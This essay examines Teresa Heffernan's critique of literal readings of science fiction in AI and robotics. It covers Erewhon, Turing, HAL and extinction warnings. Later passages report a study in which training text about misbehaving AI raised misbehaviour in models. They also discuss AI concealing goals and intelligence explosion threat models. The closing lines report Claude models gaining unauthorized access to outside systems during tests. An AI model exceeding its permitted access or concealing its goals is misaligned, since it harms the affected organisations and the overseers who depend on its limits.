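# Teresa Heffernan's critique of science fiction in AI and robotics

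## Teresa Heffernan's research and the book Cyborg Futures

Teresa Heffernan is a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Canada, who studies how people in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics use science fiction. Heffernan argues that they read it literally, taking stories as descriptions or forecasts of fact without interpreting their satire, metaphor or allegory. Fiction then takes the place of evidence, and the public discusses the machines of novels and films while the AI industry builds something else.

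Heffernan thinks this damages both fiction and science. In *JHI Circle of Fellows Spotlight*, an interview for the Jackman Humanities Institute at the University of Toronto (Johnston, 2024), Heffernan said that fiction loses its imaginative force and turns into "tech propaganda", while science gives up scepticism for prophecy and keeps only the look of science. Heffernan wants to "revive a productive tension between science and fiction". This would presumably involve engineers reading more novels, and reading them better.

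### From the novel to the robotics laboratory

Heffernan's first book, *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* (2008), is about apocalypse in the twentieth-century novel. *Veiled Figures* (2016) is about women, the veil and Orientalism, the critic Edward Said's name for a Western tradition of writing about the East as the West's exotic opposite. Both subjects are decent preparation for studying AI, a field whose leaders warn of human extinction and mention films. Scholars of apocalypse study what people do with stories about the end of the world, and scholars of Orientalism study what happens when readers mistake invention for knowledge of a real place.

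Heffernan's interest in AI began in 2010. Heffernan told Saint Mary's University that it started because "people kept referencing fiction like it was prophetic" in scientific journals and articles on the promise of AI. To a literary scholar, this was an elementary mistake. Heffernan said that fiction does not come true. It can reveal plenty about the world, "but it needs to be interpreted".

This is a reader's impression, given without a count of how many articles referred to fiction or how much their arguments depended on it. Using a novel as grounds for a prediction is a mistake in reasoning, but a novel mentioned in the first paragraph of a robotics paper is usually decoration, so the criticism has to be justified for each paper.

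Heffernan then visited some of the leading robotics laboratories in Japan and the United States, where she also came to doubt the vocabulary people used. They spoke of technology becoming more "human" or more intelligent. Heffernan thought they were describing more storage and data, faster computing and more sophisticated algorithms, and that talk of humanlike machines drew attention away from what the machines consume. The university's article gives the example of water, citing the Water Resources Center at Texas Tech University for the claim that a typical data centre uses 3 to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of about 50,000 people. That figure fits the very largest sites better than typical ones, though the general point about hidden resource use does not depend on it.

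### The project and the Halifax workshop

Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal agency, funded the project that grew out of this, "Where Science Meets Fiction: Social Robots and the Ethical Imagination". A social robot is one that interacts with people through speech, expression or gesture. The organisers explained the project's purpose in a report that survives as a Lifeboat Foundation repost, *Cyborg Futures*. They wrote that fiction had animated the conversation about robots but that the military and industry dominated it in practice, and they wanted to open it to people who study society, culture and the environment. The Lifeboat Foundation is an odd host for the report because it exists to guard against existential risks (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future), including one from AI that Heffernan regards as fiction.

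The project's website, Social Robot Futures, carries Heffernan's publications and material from the project's main public event. This was a workshop called "Cyborg Futures: Animal Life and Social Robots", held at Saint Mary's University on 31 March and 1 April 2017. (A cyborg is part organism and part machine.) Anyone could attend free or watch online. The university advertised sessions on mixed organic and non-organic bodies, rights for autonomous robots, and the tension between technological progress and the environment.

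Heffernan invited people who already worked across disciplines. Vikram Chandra, a novelist who has earned a living as a programmer, talked about the ambiguity that novelists cultivate and programmers have to remove. Louis Chude-Sokei writes on the history of race in technology. John Long is an evolutionary biologist. Illah Nourbakhsh is a roboticist who writes fictional scenarios based on the state of the science and worries about how few companies hold the capital. Heffernan evidently approves of this use of fiction, apparently because Nourbakhsh starts from the science and presents the scenarios as scenarios.

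In an interview before Recursor.tv's event *Cyborg Futures*, Heffernan traced much of the naivety in robot ethics to an "automatic idea that because something happened in fiction, now it must happen in science". Few engineers would admit to reasoning that way, so the claim is more plausible as one about habit, about which futures come to mind first and which questions go unasked. Heffernan's examples fit this reading. Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) invites its audience to think about rights for robots, and people then compare these with the rights of animals, but animal species are vanishing while robots multiply. Another example is a robot sold as a companion, which raises the question of whether its owner should put it on the curb when it breaks or a new model comes out.

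In the same Recursor.tv interview, Heffernan traces the promise that technology will defeat death back to the epic of Gilgamesh and says, less convincingly, that people today do not live to very different ages from people in ancient Greece. This is badly wrong for the average person, because life expectancy at birth has more than doubled, largely because far fewer children die. It is defensible for the longest lives, since some Greeks did reach eighty or ninety. Doubting that anybody will live forever does not require denying the rise in life expectancy.

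### The volume of 2019

The workshop led to *Cyborg Futures* (Heffernan, 2019), a 187-page collection of nine chapters in Palgrave Macmillan's series on the social and cultural study of robots and AI. The contributors come from evolutionary biology, robotics, literary theory, digital culture, anthropology, sociology and environmental studies. In the *Introduction*, Heffernan (2019) presents their shared thesis. She argues that computer science and engineering have shaped the discussion of AI, that corporate and military interests have steered it, and that its philosophy comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, including death. In her account, fiction brings this discussion to life and the media exaggerate it. The book aims to expose the resulting myths so that readers can judge the technology's risks and potential. It also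 assumes that humans and their technology are bound up with each other, so it does not simply reject machines.

Long's chapter, "Evolution Ain't Engineering", gives this thesis its strongest support from outside the humanities. Long begins with Charles Darwin, who complained in the 1872 edition of *On the Origin of Species* that misreadings of his theory were powerful, but hoped they would not last in science. Long thinks some have lasted, and singles out the idea that evolution leads to perfection.

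An engineer works out what a device must do to serve a purpose and can scrap a bad design and start again, whereas natural selection has no purpose and cannot start over. Individuals differ, partly by chance, some leave more offspring than others, and the next generation starts from whatever those parents passed on. Selection can therefore favor only the best of the variants that happen to exist, and physics and genetics limit what those variants can be. These limits also force trade-offs. For example, a stiffer tail may help an animal swim faster but make it worse at turning, in which case no tail is best at both. Because chance supplies the variation, biologists can identify the processes behind past evolution but cannot fully predict what comes next.

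Long applies all this literally to the robotics laboratory as well as to the Galápagos Islands. In earlier work, Long and colleagues built swimming robots with tails of differing stiffness and put them through rounds of selection to test whether a stiffer tail would have helped early vertebrates. The robots' evolution turned out to be as messy as that of animals. Long concludes that evolving machines, like evolving animals, have limits, and that we can know this even if we cannot predict how either will evolve.

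Heffernan probably wanted a biologist in the book because enthusiasts like to present AI as the next stage of evolution. In 2017, Heffernan objected that *Ex Machina*, a 2014 film about a humanlike robot, draws a straight line from humans to AI. Heffernan told Recursor.tv that evolutionary biologists would call that religion, and that they see evolution as more like a tree or a web.

Long's chapter refutes the argument that intelligent machines are the next step in a progression nature was already making, since evolution has no such progression. But it doesn't refute a better argument for expecting superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That argument requires only that engineers are heading there, and engineers, unlike evolution, have goals and can start again. Long's title even supports this argument: if evolution ain't engineering, the limits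 of evolution are not automatically limits on engineering. Even if a machine has limits, they could be far beyond human ones.

The fifth chapter is about war. In *Visions of swarming robots*, Crogan (2019) examines reports in which American think tanks and the US Air Force plan for robot weapons, and treats them as imagined futures that also direct funding. In one of them, *The Coming Swarm* (2014), Paul Scharre recommends that human controllers supervise a mission at command level while groups of uncrewed vehicles manoeuvre and carry out tasks on their own. Crogan responds by drawing on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argues that people think reflectively only some of the time and otherwise act on habit and reflex, but can always stop and ask whether a routine is right. Crogan worries that a swarm can only follow its routine, so letting it kill removes the point at which anyone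 might stop. Scharre does keep a human in command, so the two disagree about how much judgement a person can exercise at that distance. Crogan is surely right that this is a political question, which a planning document should not settle by assuming the answer.

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson criticizes the boom in robot ethics. She denies that ethics is a single neutral body of knowledge that companies can consult, and says it carries biases of class and sex. She also connects corporate interest in ethics to a project of redefining the human being as a kind of machine. Her first claim is easy to accept, but the last is much harder to show because it is about motive. Companies have more ordinary reasons for hiring ethicists, such as avoiding regulation.

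Nourbakhsh also wrote a chapter with Jennifer Keating on *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". They use its two inventors, a father and son both named Rossum, to represent opposite reasons for wanting to replace human labour, the wish to copy the human mechanism and the wish to make something that far surpasses its makers. They find the play's promise of universal leisure nearly intact in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts that humans and machines will merge. This comparison is the volume's method at its best because it lets the reader see how much of the forecast was already in the play, although a forecast with an old plot may still come true.

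According to Heffernan's table of contents, the remaining chapters cover demystifying the intelligent machine; AI autonomy, ecology and existential risk; *Ex Machina* and the robotics industry; and race and robotics.

### Lectures and writing since 2019

Heffernan then held three fellowships, including one at the AI Lab of the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics in 2019–20 and one at Heidelberg University in 2022–23. The Heidelberg fellowship was in a research centre for apocalyptic and post-apocalyptic studies, a field that covers both her 2008 book and her work on AI. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023), an essay in the journal *Apocalyptica*, argued that the story of AI as an evolving, autonomous being began in fiction and has no origin in science. The title uses the terms for living beings and robots in Spielberg's film. *Mecha is not Orga* (Heffernan, 2024), a lecture given in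 Nova Scotia on 1 May 2024, applied the argument to the warnings of extinction then making headlines.

The third fellowship, at the Jackman Humanities Institute in 2023–24, was titled "'Intelligence' in the Absence of Life". Heffernan asked what it can mean to speak of creativity or ethics in something that is not alive, and went back to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. The workshop's organisers described the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", but Heffernan told Johnston that the field soon treated it as gospel. The fellowship also led to a podcast, in which Heffernan also discussed regulation and the concentration of wealth in the technology industry. *Absence of Intelligence* (Johnston, 2024) introduced the podcast in September 2024.

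Heffernan has also returned to weapons, with a chapter on autonomous weapons in fiction for Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The editors' introduction partly supports Heffernan's general view. They write that weapons wholly beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility, and that people use imagination where clear definitions are missing. But they also point out that military planners deliberately commission fictional scenarios as a method for making decisions. These planners know the scenarios are invented, so they are not reading fiction literally. If this use of fiction is flawed, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in which scenarios the planners request.

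The largest public event for Heffernan's research so far was the Wiegand Memorial Foundation Lecture in Toronto on 23 February 2026. The Jackman Humanities Institute's announcement, *Where Artificial Intelligence and Fiction Meet* (2026), pairs figures from AI with the writers they draw on. It pairs Alan Turing with the Victorian satirist Samuel Butler, the investor Peter Thiel with J. R. R. Tolkien, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with Douglas Adams, and Elon Musk with Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*. These figures draw on fiction in different ways. Thiel's company Palantir, for example, takes its name from Tolkien's seeing stones, which involves no prediction about the future. The abstract also shows a change in emphasis since 2017, when Heffernan's main example was companion robots. She now asks what happens to the study of human culture when an industry turns language into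 numbers.

*Ideas*, a programme on the Canadian public broadcaster CBC, covered the lecture under the title "Literature Versus the AI Industry". On 15 June 2026, the podcast *The Data Fix* released an interview with Heffernan lasting a little over an hour. Its host, Mél Hogan, mostly covers data centres and the people who oppose them. The programme notes describe the interview's topic as "literal readings and total misreadings of sci-fi" and their influence on technology executives.

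Heffernan has not yet published a book of her own on the subject. In March 2024 Johnston reported that she was writing one titled *Where AI Meets Fiction*. The biography for her 2026 lecture, which has almost the same title as the book, lists only her two earlier monographs and *Cyborg Futures*.

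## How literal reading turns fiction into myth

Heffernan's argument starts from a difference between scientific writing and fiction. In her essay in *Apocalyptica*, she describes scientists as testing hypotheses against observation, in ways that others can repeat, to find causes and predict what comes next. A good scientific model leaves out most of the world. Novelists, by contrast, make no claim to fact, use metaphor and irony, and leave readers to interpret the result.

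A literal reader treats a story's plot as fact instead of interpreting it. Heffernan calls the result myth, a term she takes from the critic Frank Kermode, who defined it as "a fiction not consciously held to be fictive" and thought it dangerous for that reason. She argues that elites have spread convenient myths since Plato's "noble lie", and that the AI industry has one too, in which its technology is inevitable and will either save humanity or destroy it.

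Kermode's definition, however, covers only people who have forgotten that the fiction is a fiction. An engineer who credits *Star Trek* with inspiring a product has not forgotten this, and neither have the founders of Plato's city, who know they are making the story up. Heffernan accuses people in AI both of believing a fiction and of exploiting one. These accusations require different evidence, and she does not always separate them.

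### What fiction is for

Heffernan does want engineers to use fiction. *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction* goes back to a quarrel of the 1820s. Thomas Love Peacock wrote that poetry had become useless in an age of invention, and that the poet's mind moved backward like a crab. Percy Bysshe Shelley replied that people had used science to enlarge their power over the outside world while their inner world shrank for want of poetry. Heffernan thinks Peacock's side is winning. Her examples include Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that promised to help solve humanity's hardest problems but offered no courses in literature, history or philosophy, and SciFutures, a firm that hires fiction writers to advertise the futures its corporate clients prefer.

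For Heffernan, a fictional robot is no more real than a talking lion in Aesop. Writers use both to ask who counts as human and what sort of world people want to live in. She calls this capacity the ethical imagination, and believes that engineers who announce that fiction is coming true have stopped using it. (She also repeats Shelley's claim that inequality was worst in periods when calculation beat imagination. That is a historical claim, and she offers no history for it.)

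Heffernan's examples of bad readers include Jeff Bezos, who said in 2016 that people had dreamed of talking to a computer since the early days of science fiction and that "that's coming true". He was right, since people now talk to computers all day, and it is hard to call this a misreading of *Star Trek*, where the ship's computer does talk. But he left out the rest of the programme, including a society that has largely given up money. The example weakens Heffernan's complaint about fact more than her ethical complaint.

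### Butler's machines

Her main example is Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a traveller in a country whose name is nearly "nowhere" spelt backwards. Its people once had advanced machinery, until a "professor of hypothetics" wrote a book claiming to prove that machines would supplant the human race. The professor's "reasoning, or unreasoning", as Butler calls it, convinced the country, and the Erewhonians destroyed every machine that had been in use for 271 years or less. Erewhon punishes illness as a crime, and it made further invention an offence equivalent to having typhus.

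The Erewhonians settled on 271 years as a compromise, after years of arguing about the mangle, a set of rollers that washerwomen used to press laundry. They ruled the mangle dangerous and set the limit so that it just missed being protected. Heffernan takes this as proof that Butler meant the fear of evolving machines to look absurd. The episode is funny, but some poor Victorians relied on a mangle to earn a living and stay out of the workhouse. Butler's first readers may therefore have noticed a learned theory about the distant future depriving washerwomen of their income, a reading that would support Heffernan's argument even better than her own.

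She also quotes the phrase "specious misuse of analogy" from Butler's preface to the second edition, and takes him to mean that applying Darwin's theory to machines is a false analogy. The full passage, in Standard Ebooks' *Preface to Second Edition*, is less direct. Butler regrets that reviewers thought the chapters attacked Darwin, and he is surprised that none of them guessed which book such a misuse of analogy was really aimed at. He declines to name the book, but scholars usually take it to be *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. So the machine chapters are a deliberately bad argument, written to mock a theologian's way of arguing.

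Heffernan could have found better evidence in a letter Butler wrote to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. In it, Butler calls the takeover by machines an "obviously absurd theory" and says he developed it "without a particle of serious meaning". The letter is not decisive, because Butler was apologizing to a famous man he seemed to have mocked and had good reason to play the idea down.

Butler first tried out the idea of living machines in a newspaper in 1863. Two years later, according to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), he published a letter with a rival view, in which machines are extensions of the human body and can help people evolve. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he recalled asking himself whether life might be just very intricate mechanism, and why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. Since he returned to the idea over seventeen years,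 he probably saw more in it than a joke. If fiction is as open as Heffernan says, a reader who thinks the professor's argument in *Erewhon* deserves a second look has not obviously misread the book.

### What Turing took from Butler

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, read *Erewhon* in his teens. His mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed its three machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that at some stage we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

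Heffernan concludes that the source of Turing's speculation "is fiction not science". She may well be right about where he got the idea, but it matters more whether he used the novel as evidence.

In the 1950 paper Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected machines to play it well by about 2000. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but offered the ones he had. He put the brain's storage at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, favoured the low end, and guessed that the game would need only 10<sup>9</sup>, about half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might write the whole program in fifty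 years if they discarded nothing.

Because this was slow, Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. An experimenter would try one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it. He had already built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he said his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

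Butler plays no part in this. The comparison with evolution might owe something to *Erewhon*, but Turing turned it into a procedure that engineers could try, and he noted where the comparison fails. John Long stressed the same difference between evolution and engineering in *Cyborg Futures*. Heffernan also makes the paper sound more prophetic than it is. She says Turing discusses a child machine that "will evolve" and eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but Turing wrote that "we may hope" for such competition.

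Turing's 1951 talk supports Heffernan's argument better. He asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Heffernan's quotation starts just after that request. He then said that the machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control, and only then mentioned Butler, to illustrate what he meant.

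Turing did give reasons to think that machines would become cleverer than people, but none to think that they would then take control. Anyone who has read *Erewhon* can make that step without noticing. Heffernan has found a real gap in his argument, though a much smaller one than she claims.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that the imitation game was a thought experiment, and that Turing never meant anyone to recruit men, women and machines and play it. Turing kept changing its conditions, half-seriously, to unsettle critics who were sure of human superiority. His talk of an experiment at the end of the century was partly "propaganda" for research on learning machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called the test "a joke, sort of" in 2013.

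Heffernan describes Turing as "overly literal". If Gonçalves is right, Turing was also a satirist, and a critic who takes his line about machines seizing control as a straightforward prediction is reading him too literally. Turing was still serious about learning machines, and Gonçalves thinks today's language models pass the Turing test in roughly the sense Turing intended.

### The imitation game and the child machine

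Heffernan made her fullest case against Turing in a 2022 article on the same paper. She traces much of modern AI to assumptions she finds there: that intelligence is computation, that the brain is a machine, that animals are comparable to machines, that a computer's physical material hardly matters, and that programming can stand in for having children. She also lists fiction-inspired science among these assumptions, which she thinks now damage society and the planet. In the *Apocalyptica* essay, she adds that Turing replaced thinking with imitation, so that a machine succeeds by deceiving someone within the rules of a game.

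Some of Heffernan's criticism is fair. Turing compared a child's brain to a blank notebook, a comparison most parents would reject. He also said that we need not worry much about the machine's lack of legs or eyes.

The charge about deception is weaker. As Gonçalves points out, Turing said in 1951 that engineers could build a machine to do well on any range of tests, but that this would not be adequate proof because the machine would keep repeating its mistakes. He said the machine had to learn from experience, and that arranging its experiences to produce an answer decided in advance would be cheating, almost like hiding a man inside.

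Gonçalves quotes Turing complaining in 1946 about people who solve their difficulties with more equipment instead of more thought. He adds that Turing's model was the human cortex, which uses very little energy, whereas generative AI consumes unsustainable amounts of computing power. Gonçalves and Heffernan therefore have much the same objection to the present industry, but they disagree about whether Turing is to blame for it.

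### Kubrick, HAL and the laboratory

Heffernan's other long example traces ideas from AI research into fiction and back. While making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanley Kubrick consulted Minsky and I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's who expected machines to design ever better machines. Kubrick came to believe that people would soon share the world with machines at least as intelligent as themselves. He told an interviewer that most advanced computer theorists thought such machines would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. The film's computer, HAL 9000, murders most of the crew. In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke wrote that HAL could pass Turing's test "with ease", and Gonçalves credits HAL with making the test legendary. Heffernan says HAL then became a "holy grail" in the laboratory. Half a century after the film, the computer scientist David Stork was still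 lecturing on whether anyone could build a computer to match it.

The evidence for the first half of the loop is excellent because it includes Kubrick's own account. Heffernan relies mainly on Stork's question for the second half. That question shows that HAL interested researchers, but not that anyone chose a method or believed a forecast because of HAL. Comparing HAL with real computers is also a good way to find out what the film got wrong.

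The effect on the public is easier to believe. MGM's publicity promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades. Boeing, Honeywell and other companies supplied expertise and props in return for product placement, while IBM withdrew its support after learning that the film's computer commits murder. Audiences had some reason to treat HAL as expert opinion, since it was partly based on expert advice.

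### Fiction in research papers and in training data

Examples like these don't show how often researchers use fiction. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature*, Philipp Jordan and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction for six terms related to science fiction. They found 175 references in 83 papers, about 1.4% of the papers searched. They sorted these 83 papers into five themes, only one of which was robots and AI. The true figure for AI could be higher, because a keyword search misses papers that borrow a plot without naming the genre, and human-computer interaction is only a neighbouring field. Still, 1.4% does not suggest a discipline that relies heavily on fiction. If fiction has the influence Heffernan describes, it probably works more through executives' speeches, press coverage and funding than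 through the text of papers.

Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues counted the kinds of AI that appear in science fiction. Wright (2022), summarizing their study in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, reports that they found four types: machines that cannot adapt, humanlike characters, helpful "buddies", and systems that run infrastructure. The humanlike type is the most common and usually serves as a metaphor for people. This supports Heffernan's view of what fictional robots are for. It also suggests that most of the stories are a poor guide to actual AI.

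Fiction can now affect AI without anyone misreading it. Companies train language models on enormous quantities of text, including stories about hostile machines, and a model might reproduce the behaviour that the text associates with AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misbehaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the raw models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

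The researchers generated these documents for the experiment, so it does not isolate the effect of novels and films. But it does complicate a strict separation of fiction from fact. A story about a treacherous computer is not evidence about computers in general, but it may help cause a particular computer to behave as it does. Heffernan did not consider this possibility, since her argument is about how stories affect people.

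### Defences of science fiction

Some scholars reject Heffernan's premise that fictional robots are metaphors. Nocks, in *Practical Matters in Robotics and Science Fiction*, treats the stories as thought experiments, like those physicists use when they cannot run a real experiment. On this view, engineers build the machines and writers consider how the machines would affect society. Nocks adds that mid-twentieth-century authors had already written about practical problems of robot perception, power and movement that roboticists now face. She also cites the billions of dollars spent on humanoid robots, but this is a weaker point because spending on robots doesn't establish what an earlier story meant. The two readings are also compatible, since a story like Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* can be about both factory workers and robots.

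The comparison with physics is limited. When Galileo argued about falling bodies, he drew his conclusion from premises his opponents accepted. A novelist chooses both the premises and the ending, and tends to choose an ending that makes a good plot. Readers can learn from a novel that a danger is conceivable, and perhaps what living with it would be like, but not how likely it is.

*Anticipatory science fiction to foster ethical debates on AI and robotics*, by the Barcelona roboticist and novelist Carme Torras, describes a course for engineering students built on scenes from her novel *The Vestigial Heart*. In the novel, a teenager wakes from cryopreservation among people raised by robot nannies. The students discuss simulated emotions, automated decisions and who is responsible when a robot does harm. Torras cites a remark in *Nature* that science fiction helps us understand what the future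 will feel like, not what it will bring. The course uses fiction fairly literally, since the novel's robots stand for robots, but it encourages something very close to the ethical imagination that Heffernan wants engineers to have. Heffernan's real objection seems to be to using stories as forecasts, which Torras doesn't do.

Other critics share parts of Heffernan's view. She cites Isabella Hermann, who warns that stock science-fiction images can mislead when people use them to explain AI to the public. But she objects to the way Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the hopes and fears in 300 fictional and non-fictional narratives about AI into four broad categories, because this loses the history of each story and mixes fiction with fact. Her objection would be stronger if Cave and Dihal were interpreting the stories, but they wanted to know what ideas about AI the public receives, and the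 public receives fiction and non-fiction together. In *artificial intelligence and the (post-)apocalyptic imaginary*, a blogger who heard Heffernan speak in Heidelberg drew a more useful lesson from her distinction between fiction and fact, which is that critics should read the industry's forecasts as they would read fiction, even though the industry presents them as fact.

The historian Jill Lepore does roughly this in a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*. She says technology leaders read the genre badly and too narrowly, choosing Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov over Octavia Butler and Ursula Le Guin. She endorses a reading of robot apocalypse stories by the writer Ted Chiang, who said that the modern corporation already pursues one goal without pity or remorse, as the machine does in those stories.

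This is the kind of interpretation Heffernan asks for. But Lepore also calls some science fiction "terrifyingly prescient". Her favourite example is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live in cells and depend on a machine for everything until it breaks down. Heffernan ought to object to this as much as she objects to Turing's use of Butler. If Lepore can learn about data centres from Forster, it is hard to see why an engineer could not learn about AI from Butler's *Erewhon*, provided that both then examine the machines themselves.

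## Extinction warnings as fiction and as distraction

In "Orga is not Mecha", her 2023 essay in *Apocalyptica*, Heffernan applies her argument about literal reading to the belief that AI could wipe out humanity. She makes three claims about that belief and does not always distinguish between them. The first is that the fear of a rogue superintelligence comes from fiction, and the second is that it distracts people from the harm the AI industry is already doing. The third and most ambitious is that people who sincerely hold this fear cannot face their responsibility for environmental and social damage, so they unconsciously blame an imaginary machine. Heffernan calls this a psychological displacement.

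Each of these claims could be true without the others. A danger that people first read about in a novel might be real, a real danger might get too much news coverage, and someone might worry about AI with a clear conscience.

Heffernan criticized distraction from AI's real harms well before extinction warnings made headlines. In *The Dangers of Mystifying Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a three-page article for a theology journal, Heffernan (2020) wrote that myth and magic had hidden the "real threat" of AI, the wealth and power of Big Tech. She listed harms including surveillance, automated bias and tax evasion. *Cyborg Futures*, published the year before, included a chapter on AI autonomy, ecology and existential risk.

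### From the extropians to the statement of 2023

Heffernan traces the fear from Turing, who mentioned Butler, to his colleague I. J. Good, and then to the extropians and singularitarians, small late-twentieth-century groups that expected technology to defeat death. She portrays them unflatteringly, reporting that they had secret handshakes, took new names and used psychedelic drugs, and that the Extropy Institute had only about 300 members in 1994.

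In her account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom then made these ideas respectable. He founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, "rebranded himself" as a theorist of existential risk in 2005, and opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The futurist James Martin funded the institute, and Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz later did too. The Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed, and she says their donors included Musk and Peter Thiel. Heffernan concludes that technology billionaires helped a small group of men shape what the public hears about AI.

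Heffernan's outline is right, but some of her details are wrong. Bostrom founded the association with another philosopher, David Pearce. He published his paper defining existential risk in 2002, in a transhumanist journal, so he did not rebrand himself in 2005. If anything, this helps Heffernan's argument, since transhumanism and existential risk were more closely linked than she says. She places the Future of Life Institute at MIT, but it is an independent non-profit whose president, Max Tegmark, teaches there. One founder of the Cambridge centre was the astronomer Martin Rees, who has said he would rather be buried in an English churchyard than frozen in California. Heffernan leaves out the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and Thiel helped to fund, though it fits her account better than the Cambridge centre does.

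Her history also fails to explain why some of its most important figures warn about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers on neural networks and began warning the public only after language models had improved faster than they expected. Both signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023.

Heffernan describes this statement as a short open letter "warning that a superintelligent AI might evolve, outsmart humans, and turn against us". It is actually a single sentence, in which the signatories call "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Heffernan added superintelligence, evolution and rebellion, so even someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to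 design a virus could have signed the original.

Her paraphrase is a fair guess at what many signatories had in mind. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was telling reporters that an AI might conceal its goals, and the Center's website listed rogue AIs as a threat. The paraphrase is still an awkward slip for a critic who complains about careless reading. She also attributes the warning to "the AI industry", although the signatories included philosophers, pandemic researchers and climate scientists.

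### Good's intelligence explosion

Heffernan relies heavily on Good for her claim about fiction because he admitted the connection between his idea and science fiction. She quotes him calling the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

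In Good's paper, the sentence about the last invention begins with "Thus". Heffernan leaves this word off, along with the argument before it, which goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still.
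4. So once people have built the first, machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind, and people will not need to invent anything else.

None of these steps comes from a story. Good mentions science fiction to say who else had noticed the point, not as evidence for it.

The argument has gaps. Good defines the machine as better than people at design, but it does not follow that it can improve on itself, or that each improvement will be as easy as the last. Research also needs experiments, chips and electricity, which take time however clever the designer is. Good assumed that somebody would build the first machine, and thought it would probably happen before 2000. Some experts also dislike newer versions of this reasoning. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent compared forecasts based on growing computing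 power to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating from the number of transistors on a chip.

For an intelligence explosion to cause human extinction, the machines would also need aims that conflict with human survival and the means to act on them. Good allowed for this possibility with the word "provided". Hinton said in 2023 that there are very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. Heffernan describes people in the industry as fearing that machines will do to humans what humans have done to mountain gorillas. She replies that Hinton treats violence and manipulation as signs of intelligence and projects them onto machines.

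But people endangered gorillas mainly because they wanted land, wood and meat, not out of malice. The worry about AI is similarly that a capable system might cause destruction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Heffernan ought to find this plausible, since she makes a similar point about corporations, which she thinks treat nature as an inert resource.

Even if Heffernan is right that fiction gave everyone the idea of extinction by AI, the warnings could still be correct. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which countries destroy cities with atomic bombs. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The novel was no reason to accept or dismiss his worries, which proved correct because of the physics.

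An idea's origin does matter when it is the only support the idea has. If people fear AI only because they have seen *2001*, pointing this out should make them less confident. Heffernan believes this is the case, and the abstract for her 2024 talk, StFX's *DHSI East Keynote Lecture*, describes the anxiety as having "no basis in science". In 2023 this was an exaggeration, but an understandable one. Researchers had arguments and some laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal, but very little evidence from the real world.

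### The incidents of 2026

They have more now. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

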